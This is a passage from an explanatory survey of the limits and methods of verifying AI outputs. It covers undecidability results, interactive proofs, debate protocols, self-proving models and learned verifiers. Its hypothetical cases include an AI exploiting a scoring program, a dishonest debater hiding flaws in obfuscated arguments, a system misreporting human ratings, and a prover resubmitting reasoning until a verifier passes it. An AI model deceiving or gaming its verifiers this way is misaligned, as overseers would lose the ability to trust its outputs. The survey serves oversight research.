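2  If A answers "halts", loop forever.
3  Otherwise, stop.
```

Line 1 finishes because A always returns an output. If A returns "halts", line 2 makes G loop forever, so the output is false. If A returns "does not halt", line 3 stops G, so the output is also false. An accurate A can therefore only return "don't know", in which case line 3 stops G and G halts.

Someone who trusts A can work out from the text of G that G halts. An accurate A will not answer "halts", so G must reach line 3 and stop. A cannot answer "halts" itself, because the answer would then be false.

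Trust has little work to do in this version. G takes no input and A always finishes, so anyone can run G and see it stop. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof drops the assumptions about A and concerns programs that halt on *every* input. Here G receives a program P and a text T. Leaving out a check on the input format, it runs as follows:

```
1  If T is not a valid record of A examining P, stop.
2  If T ends with A passing P, run P on the input (P, T)
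   and return "Not" followed by the result.
3  Otherwise, stop.
```

Only line 2 could run forever, and G runs P there only after A has passed P as halting on every input. If A is accurate, P halts, so G halts on every input.

Suppose A passed G, and let T* be the record of A doing so. On the input (G, T*), G would reach line 2 and have to return its own result with "Not" in front of it. No computation that finishes can do that, so G would run forever on this input and A's pass would be false. Therefore, an accurate A never passes G.

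No number of trial runs would show that G halts on every input. People who trust A have a proof a few lines long, but it assumes that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, the proof may fail, because a false pass for G would produce exactly the record on which G never halts. Their advantage over A therefore depends entirely on that assumption.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the developers could train a new system, A′, to solve G, but someone can then build a new program around A′, and the same argument applies to that program. They also extend the theorem to other questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever enters a state that its designers have labelled harmful.

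The argument resembles one that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. They held that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given machine cannot prove, and that human insight therefore exceeds what any machine can do. A standard reply is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan make a narrower claim, because their theorem applies only to systems that are both accurate and trusted, and it doesn't show that people reason better in general. Their standard for human-level reasoning is also strict, since a system that outperforms every mathematician still fails it if the system can't answer for its own G.

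The difficulty also arises with finite runs. Suppose a program calls A to determine whether the program will halt within a fixed limit of T steps, stops if A answers that it will not, and otherwise loops forever. If A is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps. But A can give this answer only after running for nearly T steps, because a quicker answer would let the program stop in time and make the answer false. The question is decidable, since anyone can run the program for T steps. People who trust A can reach the answer sooner by reading a short proof, whereas A needs a computation almost as long as the one it is asked about.

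### Calibrated and always-answering systems

Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether requiring less than perfect accuracy avoids the result. They study a randomized system that is *calibrated* to within 0.25. If it answers "halts" with probability p above 0, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt".

The program that defeats this system samples the system's answers about the program itself. It uses a statistical procedure that, with probability at least 0.99, correctly tells whether p is above or below one half. If the procedure reports that p is above one half, the program loops forever. If it reports that p is below one half, the program stops. No value of p above 0 is calibrated:

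- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, which is too low.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the sampling rarely finishes, and the program halts with probability at most 0.1. Calibration requires at least 0.25.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Calibration allows less than 0.75.

A calibrated system therefore never answers "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain, but their proof shows only that it can't give the right answer, "halts". The program's probability of not halting is at most 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.25 would let the system answer "does not halt" a quarter of the time and still count as calibrated.

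Systems that are not allowed to abstain do worse. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) describes collections of basic arithmetic problems that a specialised program can answer without error if each problem has one fixed wording. But the same number can be described in many ways, including by programs that compute its digits, and any system that accepts all equivalent wordings and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. If the system may abstain, a reliable one exists. It works for a set number of minutes, then gives either a correct answer with a correct explanation or "I don't know". Given enough time, it answers every problem in the collection except one, which has several correct answers.

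### Does complexity put an output out of reach?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limits on verification apply to ordinary outputs, such as a single decision by a driving system, as well as to questions about halting and self-reference. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million. According to the abstract, every fixed sound verifier has a complexity threshold above which it cannot certify outputs that comply with a policy.

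The proof concerns a longer claim, "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". Suppose the verifier's formal system proved a claim of this form for a very large n. A program could search through all the system's proofs until it found a proof of such a claim, then print the x in that claim. The program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of n, so it is much shorter than n. The complexity of x is then below n, which contradicts the proved claim. The system therefore proves no claim of this form for any sufficiently large n.

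A verifier can still certify that x complies. For example, half of all binary texts comply with the policy "the last binary digit is 0", which satisfies Hasan's condition that compliant cases be plentiful. A verifier that reads the last digit passes every compliant text, however complex. In the longer claim, only the statement that x is complex becomes unprovable.

A weaker conclusion holds for policies whose compliant cases no program can list in full. By the same table argument as before, a sound verifier must miss infinitely many of those cases. Only finitely many texts have a complexity below any given level, so some of the missed cases lie above it. However, these cases are hard to certify because of the policy, not because of their complexity.

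Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This saves the verifier from searching for one, as certificates generally do, but it doesn't extend the range of outputs the verifier can pass. The verifier in the theorem is already a proof checker, and if an output has no proof in the verifier's system, there is none to attach.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a procedure for certifying AI systems cannot be sound, complete over every input and *tractable* all at once. A tractable procedure's running time grows only as a fixed power of the system's size. Any two of these properties are possible together. For example, a procedure that certifies every system is complete and tractable, but not sound.

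One of Agarwal's two arguments uses known results about computation. Deciding whether a property holds over the full range of inputs is NP-hard for ordinary feedforward neural networks, so no tractable method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The question is undecidable for architectures that can simulate any program, but Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes a finite counterpart of the difference between Σ₁ and Π₁. A single counterexample proves a policy unsafe, but verifying that it is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, and coNP-complete problems have no known tractable method either.

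Agarwal also argues that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs. For example, suppose a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. If the procedure tries no input in that range, it must give both systems the same verdict, so a sound procedure has to refuse both.

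That argument works only against a procedure that has access only to the system's answers. A procedure that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system itself as input, so the procedure may read θ. The three-way limit still holds for neural networks if P ≠ NP, because the hardness result implies that a sound and complete method cannot be tractable.

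Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which uses the network's weights to compute a guaranteed range for its outputs over a whole box of inputs. It certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region and was inconclusive on the largest ones. Agarwal presents this as the gap expected from the finite-inputs argument. But the method doesn't try inputs one at a time, and each range covers infinitely many of them. More likely, the ranges grow looser as the box grows. The property also may not have held everywhere in the region, since the trained network reached only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of test points. If it didn't hold everywhere, no sound verifier could have certified the whole region.

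### One program and every program

Even when no procedure works for every program, a particular program may still have a proof. The two-button program, for example, belongs to an undecidable class but has a three-line proof. Kang and Kim call it a misreading to infer from undecidability that a given program can't be proved safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that the lack of a general method for arbitrary AI systems does not prevent someone from building a provably aligned system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but also accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

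A service that must verify whatever code strangers submit will receive some true claims that it cannot pass. A developer who chooses the program can avoid most of this problem by writing the program and its proof together and discarding designs that are hard to prove correct. Kang and Kim recommend this for systems that contain AI agents.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a verifier could inspect every state that a program can reach. This is infeasible for most programs, because even 300 bits of memory, less than 38 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. An invariant avoids checking states one by one, because one line of algebra covers the step from x to 2x for every value of x.

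*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes building AI systems that always halt, so that questions about them become decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that exhaustive search can settle a question about one fixed finite system, but that no procedure can settle whether a property holds across finite systems of every size. A system that rewrites its own code may become a different finite system each time, and no algorithm can predict, for arbitrary rewrites, whether a safety property will still hold.

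This reply, too, is about a procedure for every case. A system could wait to install a rewrite until a checker has passed a proof that the new version keeps the property. It would need a proof for each rewrite it makes, but no general method for the others. It would also have to forgo safe rewrites for which it can't find a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such losses of generality as unavoidable, and the theorems support that.

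### How often the constructed cases arise

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They don't estimate how often it would meet a program like G. More speculatively, they suggest that programs may come to call general-purpose AI systems routinely, so self-reference may not be far-fetched. For instance, an AI system might review code that calls the same system. But such a call causes trouble only if the program also acts against the verdict on itself, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Someone could write such a program on purpose, but a sound verifier would just abstain on it.

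Bastounis and colleagues give a rare explicit upper bound on the length of such cases. For a system that always answers, they can write down N questions that it gets wrong, each no longer than the system's own program plus log N plus a constant of at most 3,300 (for programs in MATLAB). For a model with billions of weights, this bound is far longer than any question a person would type, but they add that shorter failures exist.

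In everyday use, sound verifiers reject or abstain on some true claims, often for fixable reasons, such as missing annotations in Verus. A user whose output did not pass can try a longer time limit, a stronger invariant or a more exact method. If all of these fail, the user can't tell whether the claim is false, is true but has no proof in the verifier's system, or has a proof that nobody has found.

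## Checking answers by questioning the system that gives them

The verifiers described so far examine only what the prover gives them. Some true claims have no known certificate short enough to read, but a verifier can check some of these by asking the prover questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power asks a powerful, untrusted prover questions based on the verifier's own random choices, then accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers.

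### Two networks and a coin

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same shape if relabelling the points of one produces the other. The relabelling is a short certificate that the shapes are the same, but nobody knows a general way to give a short certificate that they differ.

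Suppose an AI system claims that graphs G₀ and G₁ have different shapes. The verifier does the following:

1. It tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, and keeps the result secret.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks which graph this came from, and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the shapes differ, a prover with enough computing power can compare the relabelled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If the shapes are the same, random relabellings of G₀ and G₁ are equally likely to produce any particular graph. The relabelled graph then carries no information about the coin, so any answer is right with probability 1/2.

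An interactive proof has two error rates. Its *completeness error* is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim when a capable prover follows the rules. Its *soundness error* is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. With one coin toss, the completeness error is 0 and the soundness error is 1/2. If the verifier repeats the test k times with fresh coins and requires a correct answer each time, the soundness error falls to 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in 17 million after 24 tests.

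In some protocols, an honest prover can fail a test by chance, so requiring it to pass every test would make the completeness error grow with the number of tests. Requiring only a minimum number of passes avoids this. One protocol that Shu and colleagues use runs 128 independent tests and accepts the claim if at least 64 succeed. Its soundness error is at most e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, and its completeness error is below one in ten billion.

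As in the random-column test for matrix products, the probability comes entirely from the verifier's own random choices. The bound therefore holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's program, and a user doesn't need to know how the AI system works internally. The result of the coin flip must stay secret, though, because a prover that could predict it would get every false claim accepted.

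### A sum too long to add up

In another protocol, called sum-check, the verifier asks questions instead of doing an enormous calculation. For example, a prover might claim that the values of g(x, y) = 3x + xy + 1 add up to 12 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The true total is 1 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 11. All the arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, so only remainders after division by 101 matter.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, which would expose the claim. The prover sends 8x + 2 instead, whose values add up to 12.
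2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 40. The prover's formula gives 19 and the true one gives 80, so the prover must now defend the false claim that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 19.
3. The verifier asks for g(40, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 40y + 20. To reach 19, the prover sends 40y + 40.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and works out g(40, 7) for itself. The result is 98, the prover's formula gives 17, and the verifier rejects the claim.

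The prover escapes detection only if its false formula agrees with the true one at the random value. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 values, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round. The soundness error over both rounds is therefore at most 2/101, which is below 2 per cent.

A verifier can add four numbers directly, but with 400 variables the sum has 2⁴⁰⁰ terms. The protocol lets the verifier check it in only 400 rounds. Shu and colleagues use formulas of degree at most 5 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. Two different formulas of that degree agree at no more than five values, so over 400 rounds the soundness error is at most 2,000/(2⁶¹ − 1), which is below 2⁻⁵⁰.

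Sums like this can express claims about every input. A programmer can translate a logical condition into a polynomial that equals 1 on inputs that meet the condition and 0 on all others. If the prime is large enough, a total of 0 means that no input meets the condition. Testing could not settle such a claim for the two-button program because it has infinitely many sequences of presses. Here the number of inputs is finite, and the protocol covers all of them without trying each one.

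In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. An ordinary certificate is an interactive proof in which the prover sends one message and the verifier sends none. Every question in PSPACE is decidable, so interaction doesn't help with the halting problem, which is undecidable. The prover may also need far more computing power than any real system has.

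### Self-proving models

Suppose a language model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks and tells a student that the answer to a question is 42. The score is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to convince a verifier that each answer it gives is correct.

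Their definition starts from a distribution of inputs, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each input, and a hand-written verifier V with soundness error s. A model's *verifiability* is

Pr[V passes the model's answer to x],

where x comes at random from the distribution. The model is *β-self-proving* if its verifiability is at least β. In the terms used earlier, verifiability is coverage over the model's own answers. Since a wrong answer passes with probability at most s, a β-self-proving model gives the correct answer with probability at least β − s.

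The verifier's soundness holds for every input, answer and prover, but the trained model's verifiability holds only on average, so the model may fail to prove its answer to any given question. If that happens, the student knows the answer did not pass and can ask again or try a better model.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using the same kind of certificate as in the example with 8051 and 8633. To support the claim that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the prover sends the integers 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 53 divides 212 (four times) and 159 (three times), and that

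1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

As before, the equation rules out any larger common divisor. A claim of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the division test, but no certificate can support it, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

The first of Amit and colleagues' two training methods is *transcript learning*, in which the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. For greatest common divisors, the extended Euclidean algorithm can supply these records. For harder problems, a developer can sometimes choose a solution first and build a problem around it, although they warn that the model may then learn patterns specific to how the problems were built. They prove that transcript learning produces a self-proving model under assumptions that include a form of convexity, which they acknowledge does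 not hold for deep neural networks in general.

The other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, doesn't need such records. The model produces an answer and responds to simulated questions from the verifier, and training updates its parameters only if the verifier accepts the result. The model must therefore already succeed some of the time. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which has since been widely adopted for training language models, as an implementation of this method.

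Small models with 6.3 million parameters were trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested on 1,000 new pairs. In one version of transcript learning, the training records also included intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm.

| Training | Answer correct | Answer passed | Correct among answers not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
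| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

This verifier has a soundness error of 0, so every answer it passes is correct, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it. The model trained on plain transcripts gave the correct answer about 97 per cent of the time even when it failed to prove it.

Including intermediate steps helped most, and it did more than teach the models to copy the algorithm. The records stopped after a fixed number of steps, yet the models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more. The run with verifier feedback took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

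The verifier in this experiment receives two integers and checks them, without asking any questions. The results therefore show that a model can learn to supply certificates, but not how well one would learn to answer random challenges over many rounds. Each model also learned only one task, with a verifier written for that task.

### Debate before a limited judge

Sum-check works because the verifier can evaluate g anywhere, including at x = 40, which has no meaning in the original problem. The verifier has no formula like g when part of the task is human judgement. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses, and a clause counts as correct if a lawyer would approve it. Computer scientists model the lawyer as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that Shamir's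 theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems defend opposing claims and try to convince a judge who could not settle the question alone. For the contract, one system claims all the clauses are correct, the other names a clause it says is wrong, and the lawyer reads only that clause. A capable opponent that gains from winning will name a faulty clause if there is one, and if there is none, the lawyer will approve whichever clause it names. For longer arguments, the systems keep breaking the disputed step into smaller ones until the judge can decide a single step. Chen and colleagues note that debate can also decide every problem in PSPACE, and that this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

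Debate's guarantee is narrower than that of an interactive proof, which holds against every prover. According to Chen and colleagues, debate requires that training give both systems the right incentives, that the systems have equal abilities, and that one of them be truthful. If the opponent overlooks the faulty clause, or gains nothing by naming it, the contract passes. The truthfulness condition also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting.

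Some experimental evidence supports adding an opposing system. According to Zhang and colleagues, studies found that human and language-model judges were less accurate when they questioned a single system than when two systems debated. In these studies, the single system had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

The 2018 proposal allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set two stricter goals. Defending the correct answer should take little more computation than finding it, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the computation is. They prove that debate can meet both goals in several settings, including one in which the human's judgements vary at random. They also checked the main theorem for that setting in the proof assistant Lean. The results apply to tasks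 that someone can write as a computation that includes human judgements as steps. Zhang and colleagues observe that these judgements define what counts as correct, so the protocol would not detect a mistake that human judges such as lawyers consistently make.

A dishonest debater may also present an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. For example, let N be the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. Fast tests can show, without finding a factor, that N is not prime. A dishonest system claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor of N. The opponent knows that at least one of these thousand claims is false, but identifying it would mean locating a factor, which may be beyond both systems. If the opponent has to name a false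 claim, it will probably name a true one and lose.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, splits its claim into statements. The other, the estimator, assigns each statement a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to name a false one. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that statement. In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand statements a probability of 99.9 per cent. Together, these small doubts would undermine the conclusion, even though the estimator can't locate the factor.

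The same small doubts could undermine a correct argument with a thousand true steps, because a prover would find it hard to show that 99.9 per cent is too low a probability for each step. The protocol therefore assumes that the correct answer has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. A long argument that needs every step to be true may not be stable.

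### One prover and many human judgements

Chen and colleagues ask when a single prover is enough for a task that involves an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that one prover can't be enough for every such task. For example, the contract is correct only if all 1,000 clauses are, so a false report about one clause can change the result, and the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about nearly every clause.

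The verifier's task is easier when the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI system collects 10,000 human ratings and reports that most are favourable. If the report is false and the result is robust to changes in 5 per cent of the ratings, the system must have misreported more than 500. The verifier asks the system to commit to all the ratings, then picks some at random and checks them with the people who gave them. Each check misses the fraud with probability at most 0.95, so 90 checks all miss it with probability below 1 per cent, whether there are 10,000 ratings or ten million.

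The commitment has to come first, because otherwise the system could change its report after receiving the verifier's choice of ratings. Chen and colleagues use checksums to prevent this when later questions to the oracle depend on earlier answers. Some of their protocols are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Others need fewer rounds but are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

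They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps less with the contract than it might seem. With five lawyers per clause there are 5,000 judgements, and changing three of them can still reverse the verdict on one clause and therefore on the whole contract, so the verifier would need well over a thousand checks.

### Language models as provers and verifiers

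Shu and colleagues tested language-model agents as provers. Their benchmark has 100 test cases, of which 36 require a certificate, 40 require a multi-round interactive proof and 24 use existing proof tools such as Lean. The verifier is always an exact program. All six families of multi-round problems have a soundness error below 2⁻²³, and five have a completeness error of 0. An agent gets one attempt and ten minutes.

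GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24 of the 40 multi-round cases, the highest score, and Kimi K3 passed 3, the lowest. Every case is a true claim, so these scores are true-pass rates and don't measure false passes, which the mathematical bounds cover. An ideal prover with enough time would pass essentially all of the cases.

Many failures had little to do with the mathematics. Among the failed multi-round runs, 44 per cent of Sol's and 58 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's involved errors in following the protocol or managing tools and time. Terra's score rose from 9 to 14 with practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission. Terra passed 22 with a description of how each problem was built and a strategy for solving it.

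Replacing the exact verifier with a language model removes the guarantee. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model use three to five separate sub-claims to defend an answer to a multiple-choice question. A second model could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the most doubtful sub-claim. Sedoc and colleagues then compared the answers accepted without revision against all the others.

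On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to Claude Haiku 4.5. The accepted answers made up 77 per cent of the total and were 84.2 per cent accurate, against 52.2 per cent for the rest. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the difference depended on the pair of models:

| Prover | Verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Difference in points |
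|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 |

With the weakest pair, accepted answers were more likely to be wrong than rejected ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it vaguely recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate. The strongest pair separated correct answers from wrong ones much better, but about four in ten accepted answers were still wrong.

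In the graph protocol, each coin toss gives an independent chance of at least 1/2 of catching a false claim, so repetition makes a false pass less likely. Repeating the dialogue would not reduce the error in the same way, because a language model that lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake is likely to miss it again. The probability of a false pass for that claim may therefore stay close to 1.

A simpler alternative to the dialogue is to ask the model each question several times and accept an answer only if it is the same every time. When Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72 per cent of the questions, and those answers were 91.5 per cent accurate. A stricter version of the dialogue accepted 65 per cent of the answers, with 89.9 per cent accuracy, though it used about six model calls per question instead of eight. Users can't calculate the gap on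 new questions, because that requires knowing which answers are correct. This contradicts Sedoc and colleagues' argument that users can tell from a collapsing gap, without the correct answers, that the questions are too hard for the verifier.

### Human reviewers who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues have a person act as the verifier and try to preserve a guarantee by allowing for the person's mistakes. In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of the J requirements, a correctly executed check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J.

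If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

1 − c/J.

The organiser starts a score at 1 and divides it by this bound after each passed check. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. The organiser must also set a maximum number of rounds, and rejects the claim if the score hasn't reached 1/δ by then.

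With J = 20, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 66 passed checks. Going through all 20 requirements twice takes only 40 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, has a 1 per cent chance of missing a single conflict. Random checks save effort only when a false claim would fail a large share of them. The random-column test for matrix products exposes any wrong product at least half the time, so six passed tests are enough with the same c and δ. Sum-check does even better, because a false formula disagrees with the true one at almost every value.

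Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the model responds adequately 98 per cent of the time and the reviewer checks correctly 90 per cent of the time. The guaranteed probability that a true claim passes all six rounds is then (0.98 × 0.9)⁶, or about 47 per cent. If both figures are 99 per cent, five rounds are enough for the matrix test, and a true claim passes them all with probability at least 90 per cent.

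These results depend on the value of c, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an input. Their simulations used language models instead of human participants, so they don't estimate c. The value must also hold after any answer the model might give, including one written to confuse the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

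## Verifiers learned from examples

A verifier can check an equation by multiplying because the test for a true equation can be written down, but nobody has written down a complete test for whether a proof in ordinary English is valid. To check outputs like these, developers usually train a verifier on examples that people have marked true or false. The examples alone don't determine whether any other output is true, so a guarantee that the verifier never passes a false output needs an assumption that connects the examples to other outputs.

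### Passing only what every candidate passes

Suppose a program scores each output, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The developer assumes that an output is true exactly when its score is above some threshold, but she doesn't know the threshold. She has two labelled examples, a false output that scored 0.3 and a true output that scored 0.7.

The threshold must then be at least 0.3 and below 0.7. For any threshold in that range, outputs that score 0.7 or more are true and those that score 0.3 or less are false, so the verifier can pass the first group and reject the second. Between those scores, the answer depends on the threshold, so the verifier abstains. It passes 30 per cent of outputs, which is its coverage, rejects 30 per cent and abstains on 40 per cent. If the real threshold is 0.5, its true-pass rate is 60 per cent.

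The verifier passes an output only if every candidate threshold that fits the examples classifies it as true. The correct threshold is one of these candidates, so the verifier never passes a false output. More examples rule out more candidates, so the verifier misses fewer true outputs. With a correct threshold of 0.5 and 99 random examples, the lowest score among the true examples is on average about 0.01 above the threshold, and the verifier misses only about 2 per cent of true outputs.

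The idea goes back at least to 1988. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) calls a learning method *reliable* if the program it produces never gives a false "yes" or "no", though it may answer "I don't know". A program that always answers "I don't know" would meet this condition, so Rivest and Sloan also required the program to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability over the choice of examples, it answers "I don't know" on only a small fraction of cases.

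Rivest and Sloan used reliability to teach a complicated concept in stages. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the American tax rules on who counts as a dependent. A teacher starts with simple parts, such as "my child or my parent", and builds later parts from earlier ones. At each stage, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. It uses a new example only if the formulas kept for each earlier part all agree on it, so mistakes can't build up from stage to stage. The finished program might still answer "I don't know" about a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter, because such cases are too rare to appear among the examples.

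El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no other zero-error method decides more cases than the unanimous rule, counting both passes and rejections. In particular, abstaining whenever a classifier's confidence falls below some level, which is the usual practice, is not the optimal method. With a finite number of candidates, the share of cases that the unanimous rule decides approaches 100 per cent as examples accumulate. The guaranteed shortfall is roughly proportional to the number of candidates divided by the number of examples. (El-Yaniv and Wiener call this share "coverage", a broader use of the word that counts rejections as well as passes.)

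With infinitely many candidates, the share of cases decided may never rise above zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for linear classifiers, which separate true from false cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Suppose the cases are points on a circle, and all those seen so far are true. A line can still separate any unseen point from all the others, so some remaining candidate counts that point as false, and the verifier must abstain on every new point. The result depends on how the cases are distributed. For mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a lower limit on the share decided that rises with more examples.

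### When no candidate is correct

Suppose the developer's assumption is wrong, and outputs that score above 0.9 are false because an AI system has learned to exploit the scoring program. Her two examples are still consistent with a threshold, so she can't detect the error from them. The verifier passes every output that scores from 0.7 to 1, and a third of those outputs are false.

An example above 0.9 would expose the error, because no threshold would fit the data. But a carelessly written program that passes any output no remaining candidate rejects would then pass every output, because no candidates would remain.

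A labelling mistake can also eliminate the correct candidate. If someone mislabelled the output at 0.3 as true, the verifier would pass everything from 0.3 up. With a real threshold of 0.5, two in seven passes would be false.

El-Yaniv and Wiener assume throughout that the labels are correct and that one of the candidates is perfect. They add that perfect learning makes little sense when the data are noisy. The assumption can be reasonable for a puzzle with a fixed list of possible rules, but it is much harder to defend for a language model trained to grade proofs, where the candidates are the possible settings of the model's weights. Nobody knows whether any setting would accept exactly the valid proofs. Even if one did, checking whether all the settings that fit the data agree would be infeasible.

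### Checking a chain of reasoning

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that read a line of reasoning step by step and stop at the first step that doesn't follow. It assumes that a known set H of candidates contains a perfect verifier. The number of examples a learner needs to find a good verifier depends on which errors the learner must avoid and on what the examples contain.

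The table applies their formulas to a set of 1,000 candidates. The performance levels hold with probability at least 95 per cent over the choice of examples. The guarantee of no false passes in the last row holds with certainty if the assumption about H is true.

| What the learned verifier achieves | What each example contains | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% errors on reasoning from the same source as the examples | One line of reasoning, with its first faulty step marked | 100 |
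| No errors at all on at least 90% of problems | A problem and all its correct lines of reasoning | 100 |
| No false passes on any problem, while passing at least 90% of correct reasoning | A problem and one of its correct lines of reasoning, chosen at random | About 7,000 |

The two figures of 100 come from the formula (ln |H| + ln 20)/0.1, where |H| is the number of candidates. Doubling |H| adds only about 7 examples. The formula for the last row uses |H| itself instead of its logarithm, so doubling |H| nearly doubles the number of examples.

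Like other statistical claims, the 10 per cent error rate doesn't hold against a prover that adapts. Balcan and colleagues describe an AI system that finds out which step the verifier rejected, replaces that step and resubmits the reasoning until it passes.

When the examples include every correct line of reasoning for a problem, the learner can also work out what is faulty, because any step that departs from all of them must be wrong. For most problems from the same source as the examples, the resulting verifier rejects every faulty line of reasoning, however the prover found it. "Faulty" here means missing from the supplied list, so the verifier should reject even a valid proof if the list omits it.

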